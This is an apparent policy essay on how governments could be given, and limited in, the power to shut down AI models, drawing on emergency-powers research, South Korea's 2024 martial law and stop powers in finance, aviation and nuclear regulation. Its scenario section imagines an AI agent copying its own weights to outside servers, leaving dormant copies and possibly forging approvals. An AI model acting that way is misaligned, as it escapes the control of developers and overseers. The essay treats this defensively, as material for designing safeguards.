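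Rozenshtein expects courts to allow most of this because they usually defer to presidents on national security. Since he spoke, courts have in some cases been less deferential than he feared. He cited the tariffs imposed under emergency economic powers as an example of how far those powers reach, and the Supreme Court struck them down four months later. Legal limits can also remain effective as technology improves. An AI system may be able to find every visa overstay, but the government still has to prove contested cases, and judges cannot hear millions of them at once. Congress, journalists and defence lawyers can use AI as well.

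These are good reasons to doubt that the law already permits everything he describes. They give less assurance that courts would act quickly, since the tariff ruling came about a year after the first of those tariffs took effect. Rozenshtein admits that he is more confident about the problem than about his remedies, which include a 30- or 60-day limit on emergencies and an independent inspector general for AI. He also thinks the government should use AI, because AI could make its services faster and fairer. His argument is therefore strongest as a warning about combining powers, since a shutdown order is more dangerous when the president can also monitor every official asked to carry it out.

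### What happens to democracies in emergencies

No country has used an AI shutdown to seize power, so the best available evidence comes from ordinary states of emergency. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They used ratings by V-Dem, a research project that draws on more than 3,000 country experts, and controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality. The ratings showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or collapse, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). When serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed 86% of the time.

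A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, covers the same number of countries and the same years but raises the estimate to 75%. The change suggests the exact figure depends on how researchers do the analysis. The 75% is also a relative increase in risk. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise begin to erode in some period, a 75% increase would make it 7 in 100, so most democracies still would not begin to erode.

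Some of the democratic decline that Lührmann and Rooney associate with emergencies may come from the crises behind them. A war or an uprising may lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) compares countries involved in 135 armed conflicts since 1948 with countries that stayed at peace. Ten years after a conflict began, the countries that fought scored 13% lower on democracy, although the median conflict lasted only three years.

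But emergency powers may be one way a crisis does damage. Benmelech and Monteiro found that democracy declined in civil wars but not in wars between states, and only when the government won. The decline came through censorship, purges of judges and suspended constitutions, and it did not improve a government's chances of victory. They conclude that leaders use war to take powers they could not easily get in peacetime.

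Causation can also run the other way, because a leader who is already dismantling democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney themselves compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. One way to separate cause from symptom is to look at emergencies that leaders did not choose. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz found that in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, democratic decline was associated with emergencies over man-made events at home but not with those over natural disasters. This suggests that the danger lies in a leader's freedom to decide what counts as an emergency, rather than in the declaration itself. An AI incident would probably resemble the man-made kind, since officials would have to interpret technical evidence that few others could see.

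COVID-19 was another test, because it affected nearly every country at once. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* warned in 2020 that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that the first two years of the pandemic had little effect on the worldwide trend in democracy, although the pandemic worsened existing weaknesses in some countries. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* concludes that most states that formally suspended treaty rights did not use the suspension to commit more violations.

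When leaders abuse emergencies, the effects can be drastic. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines five countries that had been stable democracies before they declined. From 2015, Hungary's government relied on successive emergencies over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, often gaining powers unrelated to the crisis. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's government ruled by emergency for two years, closing media outlets, purging the courts and changing the constitution to give the president far more power. Because the study covers only countries that declined, it cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline, but it does show how leaders use them.

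Legal conditions help only if leaders obey them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Declarations were more often unconstitutional in countries that required a second legislative chamber to approve them. One likely reason is that a stricter rule prohibits declarations that a looser one might allow, so a high rate of violations is weak evidence against a strict rule.

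### How South Korea's legislature stopped martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. A military decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly building. About two and a half hours later, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it before dawn.

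The constitution helped in two ways. It requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members demand it, and he has no veto, whereas an American president can veto a resolution that ends his emergency. The Assembly also has a single chamber, in which the opposition already had a majority, so the opposition did not have to wait for a second chamber to act or persuade the president's supporters.

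The members still had to reach the room, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast himself live climbing a fence to get in, according to JURIST's *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2025). The Israel Democracy Institute credits a large and rapid public response, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, but his troops did not do so.

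The Assembly impeached Yoon within two weeks of his declaration of martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. The court held that judges may review such a declaration even though it is a high-level political decision, according to an unofficial translation by Korea Pro. It upheld all five charges, which included sending troops against the Assembly, raiding the election commission and ordering the arrest of politicians and judges, Asia Times reported. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* notes that Korean courts had condemned earlier emergency decrees only after the country became a democracy.

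The duty to consult the cabinet did not stop Yoon. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he called 11 cabinet members to his office, where several say he only told them what he had decided. He failed to call nine others or told them too late. He then falsified the official proclamation to hide this and later destroyed it. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for these and related offences, while Yoon was appealing a life sentence for rebellion. The Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, because the Secretary must consult two other officials but does not need their agreement.

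*Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (Delury, 2025) presents the end of martial law as a victory for the constitution. The constitution did give the Assembly the power to end martial law, but the vote could take place only because soldiers held back and members could broadcast what was happening. AI could weaken both conditions. Armed drones at the doors might carry out orders that soldiers would resist, and a government could use its control over AI and communications services to keep members from organising. A legislature would also find it harder to react to a secret shutdown order than to soldiers on live television.

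### If nobody has the power

If these dangers led us to deny everyone the power to order a shutdown, developers would keep control of the most capable systems, and no outsider would have the right to stop an executive with exclusive access to one. The government would also keep its existing powers. In June 2026 Lutnick acted without needing a shutdown law, using export rules that contained fewer safeguards than the FRONTIER Act would.

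Developers are less dangerous than governments in one important respect, since they have no police, army or courts. A company executive who wanted to rule would first have to acquire force or influence over those who have it, while a president who abuses a shutdown power already has both. The case for denying a government this power is therefore strongest where it has already weakened its courts and opposition. Peltz found that emergency powers are less open to abuse where the high court is independent and opposition parties can investigate the government. A narrow shutdown power probably reduces the overall danger of a takeover in such a country, but elsewhere it may mainly help the people most likely to attempt one.

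### A power to stop and a power to command

A designer might try to reduce the danger by letting officials switch a model off but not decide what it does or whom it serves while it is running. A model that is off cannot write propaganda, choose whom to arrest or break into an opponent's network.

The distinction helps against two of the abuses. If the law forbids the government to copy or run a model it has ordered shut down, officials cannot lawfully use a shutdown to take over the model. An attacker who stole a switch that could only stop models might cause serious disruption but could not turn those models against their users.

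The distinction between stopping models and commanding developers gives much less protection when officials benefit from others losing access. They could obtain exclusive access by stopping everyone else's models and keeping their own, without commanding any developer. A law could require the government to stop using any model it withdraws from the public. Military commanders would object that this might disarm them during an attack, and officials could avoid the rule by relying on a model they had chosen not to withdraw.

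Officials can also make a developer do what they want by threatening to shut down its model or keep it off. The promises that Anthropic made in June to get its models back may have been sensible, but Congress had not required them. An official with worse motives could use the same method to demand a model that spies on the opposition. Officials can demand more when the developer loses more each day its model is off, and when they can keep it off longer without giving reasons.

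## Setting the limits: shared approval, time limits and restoration

Lawmakers can reduce officials' leverage over developers by dividing the decision to stop a system among several people and setting in advance how a stop order ends, but few have done so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies what to preserve or when the system may run again. Congress may have little time to improve on these instruments. Lieu, who has joined the House Democratic leadership, wants his shutdown bill passed before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

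### Stopping banks, aircraft and reactors

Title II of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act lets the US government take over a failing financial company whose bankruptcy would endanger the wider financial system. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* normally requires written recommendations from the boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), each approved by two-thirds of the board's serving members. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then make seven findings, including that no viable private alternative would prevent the default. Congressional leaders must receive a written explanation within 24 hours of the takeover, and Congress's auditor reviews the decision later.

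If the company objects, the Secretary must petition a federal court in Washington in secret, and the company can oppose the petition at a hearing. Under the U.S. Code, the government wins automatically if the judge has not ruled within 24 hours. The judge can consider only whether the Secretary was arbitrary in finding that the company is failing and that it counts as a financial company, so the judge cannot review the other five findings. No court can suspend the takeover during an appeal.

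In March 2023, officials used a related power that needs the same approvals. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, and by Sunday both boards and the Treasury had agreed to guarantee its uninsured deposits and those of Signature Bank. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, argues that Congress made clear in 2008 that it did not want agencies to create such broad guarantees without its agreement. Several bodies can therefore agree to intervene within a weekend, but requiring their joint approval does not guarantee that they will stay within the limits Congress intended.

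Bank supervisors already have a bank's accounts and can check them against a definition of insolvency, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Title II also puts the government in control of the company, which a shutdown law should forbid.

Aviation regulators need fewer approvals. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in five months, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft throughout the United States. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the wreckage and from satellite tracking. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The order had no end date, and anyone with a substantial interest in it had 60 days to challenge it in a court of appeals.

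The aircraft returned after what the FAA says was a 20-month review. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the ban ended at once for newly certified aircraft, but existing American ones needed specified corrections before their next flight, and operators had to retrain their pilots. Operators had to show that they had removed the risk, but Perez points out that the return did not depend on finishing the accident investigation.

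The FAA grounded the aircraft only after regulators in dozens of countries had done so, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). President Trump announced the American grounding himself, reversing the agency's initial support for the aircraft, as Reints (2019) reported in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*. The FAA had certified the design, so grounding it meant doubting its own judgement. An AI agency that tests models before release would have the same problem.

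The comparison with aviation fails in other ways. A grounded aircraft stays where it is and cannot copy itself. And the FAA acted after 346 people had died, whereas an AI regulator may have to act before anyone is hurt.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can make an order effective immediately when public health or safety requires it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* requires it to state its reasons. The recipient can ask a hearing officer to set aside the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff then have five days to reply and must persuade the officer that they have adequate evidence. But the officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime, and a ruling against the staff has no effect until the commissioners act on it.

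A full hearing can take years. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) describes a January 2006 order that barred David Geisen, a former reactor employee, from the industry for five years. The hearing board ruled in 2009 and the commissioners in 2010, when most of the five years had passed. Reactors are also few, licensed and fixed in place, whereas officials may not even know that a copy of an AI model exists.

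A less famous power suits AI better because it lets a government agency act at once and lets a judge outside the agency stop it. Under the U.S. Code, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American mortgage companies, can issue certain temporary orders that take effect on delivery. The company then has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend the order.

### Safeguards and their costs

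The body that certifies that a model is dangerous should not be able to order its shutdown or take custody of it. An official who wants to invent an emergency then has to persuade someone else to certify false facts. This separation delays a shutdown by hours, and a technical body that is too reluctant to certify danger can block an order that people need. To avoid the FAA's difficulty, the technical body should not be the one that approved the model for release.

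Requiring a second approval protects against one dishonest or frightened official but adds another person who may be unreachable. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of accepting an unjustified order and, separately, a 5% chance of being unreachable.

| Rule | Chance that an unjustified order passes, if everyone is reachable | Chance that too few approvers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 5% |
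| Both of two | 1% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring any two of three approvers is the best compromise, but the figures are correct only if the approvers judge independently. If one president can appoint and dismiss all three, the chance of an unjustified order may be close to 10% again. A cabinet secretary, a member of a bipartisan commission and a judge would be more independent of each other. Vacancies also weaken shared approval. Because Title II counts only serving members, two people could decide the Federal Reserve's vote if four of the seven seats on its board were empty.

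Officials should also have to explain why a narrower measure would not work, which makes it harder to use a small fault as a pretext for a large shutdown. Perez cites the 2023 recall of two million Teslas over a steering feature, which the company carried out through a software update while every car stayed on the road. By contrast, a court in 2010 blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling, imposed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

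But comparing measures takes time, and a system that resists control can adapt after a mild first step. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and escalating measures, planned in advance, for systems that resist. Officials would then not have to design the next step during the incident.

When an emergency order expires automatically, delay hurts the government instead of the company. The Clean Air Act limits some emergency orders to 60 days. But a dangerous model could go back into use because officials were slow or because its developer withheld records until the order expired. A judge could extend the deadline by however long the developer withheld the records. Later renewals should require larger majorities, as Ackerman proposes.

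The law must also forbid a new order based on the same facts. When the court blocked the drilling ban, the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first ban.

Written reasons prevent officials from changing their explanation later. They need not take long to write, since the FAA's grounding order was only two pages long. After the 2023 bank rescues, a US House committee report set out a proposal to make agencies document the data behind such decisions and report to Congress within days. In AI cases, published reasons could reveal how to repeat an attack, so officials may need to put some details in a secret annex for the judge and security-cleared lawyers.

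A published test for restoring service stops officials from adding demands while the model is off. They should set the test when they issue the order and change it only if new evidence emerges. A badly drafted test can be impossible to pass, such as one that requires a developer to prove that no copy of its model exists anywhere in the world.

Reviewers need the model's weights and records to judge the order, and the developer needs the weights to resume service. But someone could steal or misuse the preserved weights. One solution is to encrypt them and split the key between the developer and a court, so that neither can run the model alone.

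How officials stop a system matters too. Perez notes that cutting the power may destroy logs. He also describes the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train and left its engine off, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and without it the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people. Officials who stop a model that is managing a hospital's supplies or a power grid must likewise know what will take over its work.

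According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), customers usually have no contractual remedy when an order withdraws a hosted model, so compensation would help them. Payment, like review, should depend on whether the evidence supported the order when it was issued. The law could pay customers from a general fund and charge the agency only when a court finds that officials ignored evidence. Officials would then have a reason to check their facts but less reason to hesitate in a real emergency.

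Even a well-designed stop mechanism works only if people use it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence that the campaign helped, and training alone may not be enough. Pilots abandon only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches they are supposed to abandon.

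Regular drills would help, though they interrupt work. If drills reward only speed, staff learn to obey any message that looks official, so some drills should include a forged order that staff ought to refuse. Attackers do target safety systems. In 2017 investigators found malware in the controllers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant safely.

### A model that copies itself

Suppose a developer hosts a model whose weights fill one terabyte. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, monitoring software reports that an agent running on the model has copied the weights to two outside servers, one belonging to an American cloud provider and one abroad. At 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second, each copy takes about 13 minutes:

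1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes per second = 800 seconds

No official could approve an order that quickly. If the developer had capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, a copy would have taken about 22 hours. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends slowing a system down whenever it can act faster than its overseers can detect and intervene.

Suppose also that the law contains the safeguards above. An independent technical office certifies the facts, and any two of a cabinet secretary, a commissioner and a judge can approve an order lasting up to 72 hours. A different judge reviews the order within 24 hours. The full commission can extend it by up to 30 days at a time with a court's approval, but only the legislature can continue it past 90 days.

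| When | Who acts | What they do | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The developer's engineer on duty and the American cloud provider | Cut the model's outgoing connections, cancel its credentials, isolate the American server and save the logs | One credible alert |
| First day | The technical office, two approvers and a reviewing judge | Certify the facts by hour 6, suspend agents on this version by hour 8 and hold a hearing by hour 32 | Matching files on the outside servers and no record that anyone authorised the transfer |
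| First week | The commission and a court | Extend the order before hour 80 or let it lapse | A list of all transfers, the likely cause and a reason why the agents cannot yet run safely |
| Third month | The technical office and, if necessary, the legislature | Restore service in stages, or vote before day 90 on whether to continue the order | Independent tests of the repaired system and an account of every known copy |

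In the first hour, the engineer should not need a manager's permission. California adopted a similar rule for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit may order one. If the engineer does nothing, the technical office should be able to ask the company that runs the developer's machines to isolate them. Officials would have to ask the foreign government to act on the server abroad.

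The order at hour 8 covers only agents on one version, so customers can keep using older versions and ordinary chat. Gruetzemacher warns that a system may leave dormant copies that restart when restrictions end, and he would remove the threat before relaxing the restrictions. But once the developer has fixed the flaw, a hidden copy abroad is no reason to keep customers offline. Withdrawing their service does nothing to the copy, and the search for it can continue after the order ends.

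If the secretary cannot be reached, the commissioner and the judge can approve the order. An attacker or the model itself might forge an approval, so the developer should confirm each one through a separate channel before acting.

The case is harder if an executive at the developer arranged the copying, because the engineer's alert might never reach the government. The cloud provider therefore needs its own duty to report unusual transfers. It could then secure the machines on a judge's order before the executive found out.

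The copies might also have gone to a government agency, with the secretary's approval. The commissioner and the judge could then order a shutdown without the secretary, if the technical office could report to them directly. But they could not force soldiers or intelligence officers to switch the copies off.

### A false alarm and a political order

The transfer might instead have been a backup that one engineering team arranged without telling the security team. The engineer on duty would still be right to cut the connection, even though that would mean a failed backup and a few hours' work. When the technical office asked who had authorised the transfer, the developer would find the record, and no order would follow. If the record turned up only after an order was issued, the judge could lift the order at the hearing. Otherwise the order would lapse on Friday morning.

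Customers could still lose up to three days' use of their agents. Repeated false alarms would be more dangerous, because staff would learn to dismiss them. In 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar fault. The alarms were signs of a toxic release that killed four workers.

In another version, the secretary wants the model shut down before an election because journalists are using its agents to investigate the government. An agent has copied some files, but only between the developer's own servers. An honest technical office would certify that, and it would not meet the trigger. If the secretary bullied the office into a vaguer certificate, the order would still need approval from the commissioner or the judge, who could ask why such a small fault called for a shutdown. The certificate should also list other models known to have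 done the same thing and what officials did about them, so that selective enforcement is visible.

Some abuses would still succeed. If the secretary got an order approved on the Saturday before a Tuesday election, and the reviewing judge deferred to the government on Sunday, the model could stay off until election day. The law could require all three approvals in the month before an election, but then one absent or partisan approver could block an order in a real emergency.

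A private threat that never becomes an order would bypass all of these safeguards. Legislators could require officials to record all conversations with developers about possible orders, but an official making an illegal threat would probably not record it. The procedure would also fail if the secretary, the commissioners and the judges were all loyal to the same president.

### A checklist for any proposed power

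- Who certifies the danger, and would they gain from an order or have an earlier decision to defend?
- How many people must approve, who can dismiss them, and what happens if one is absent or is the source of the danger?
- Must officials show that a narrower measure would fail, and say what will take over the system's work?
- When does the order lapse, who must act to renew it, and can officials issue another on the same facts?
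- Can the developer and its customers see the reasons and quickly reach a judge who can suspend the order?
- What must the developer show to get the model back, and can officials add conditions later?
- Who keeps the weights and records, and what stops the government from running the model itself?
- Who pays if the evidence did not support the order?
- Have the people involved practised both carrying out a real order and refusing a forged one?
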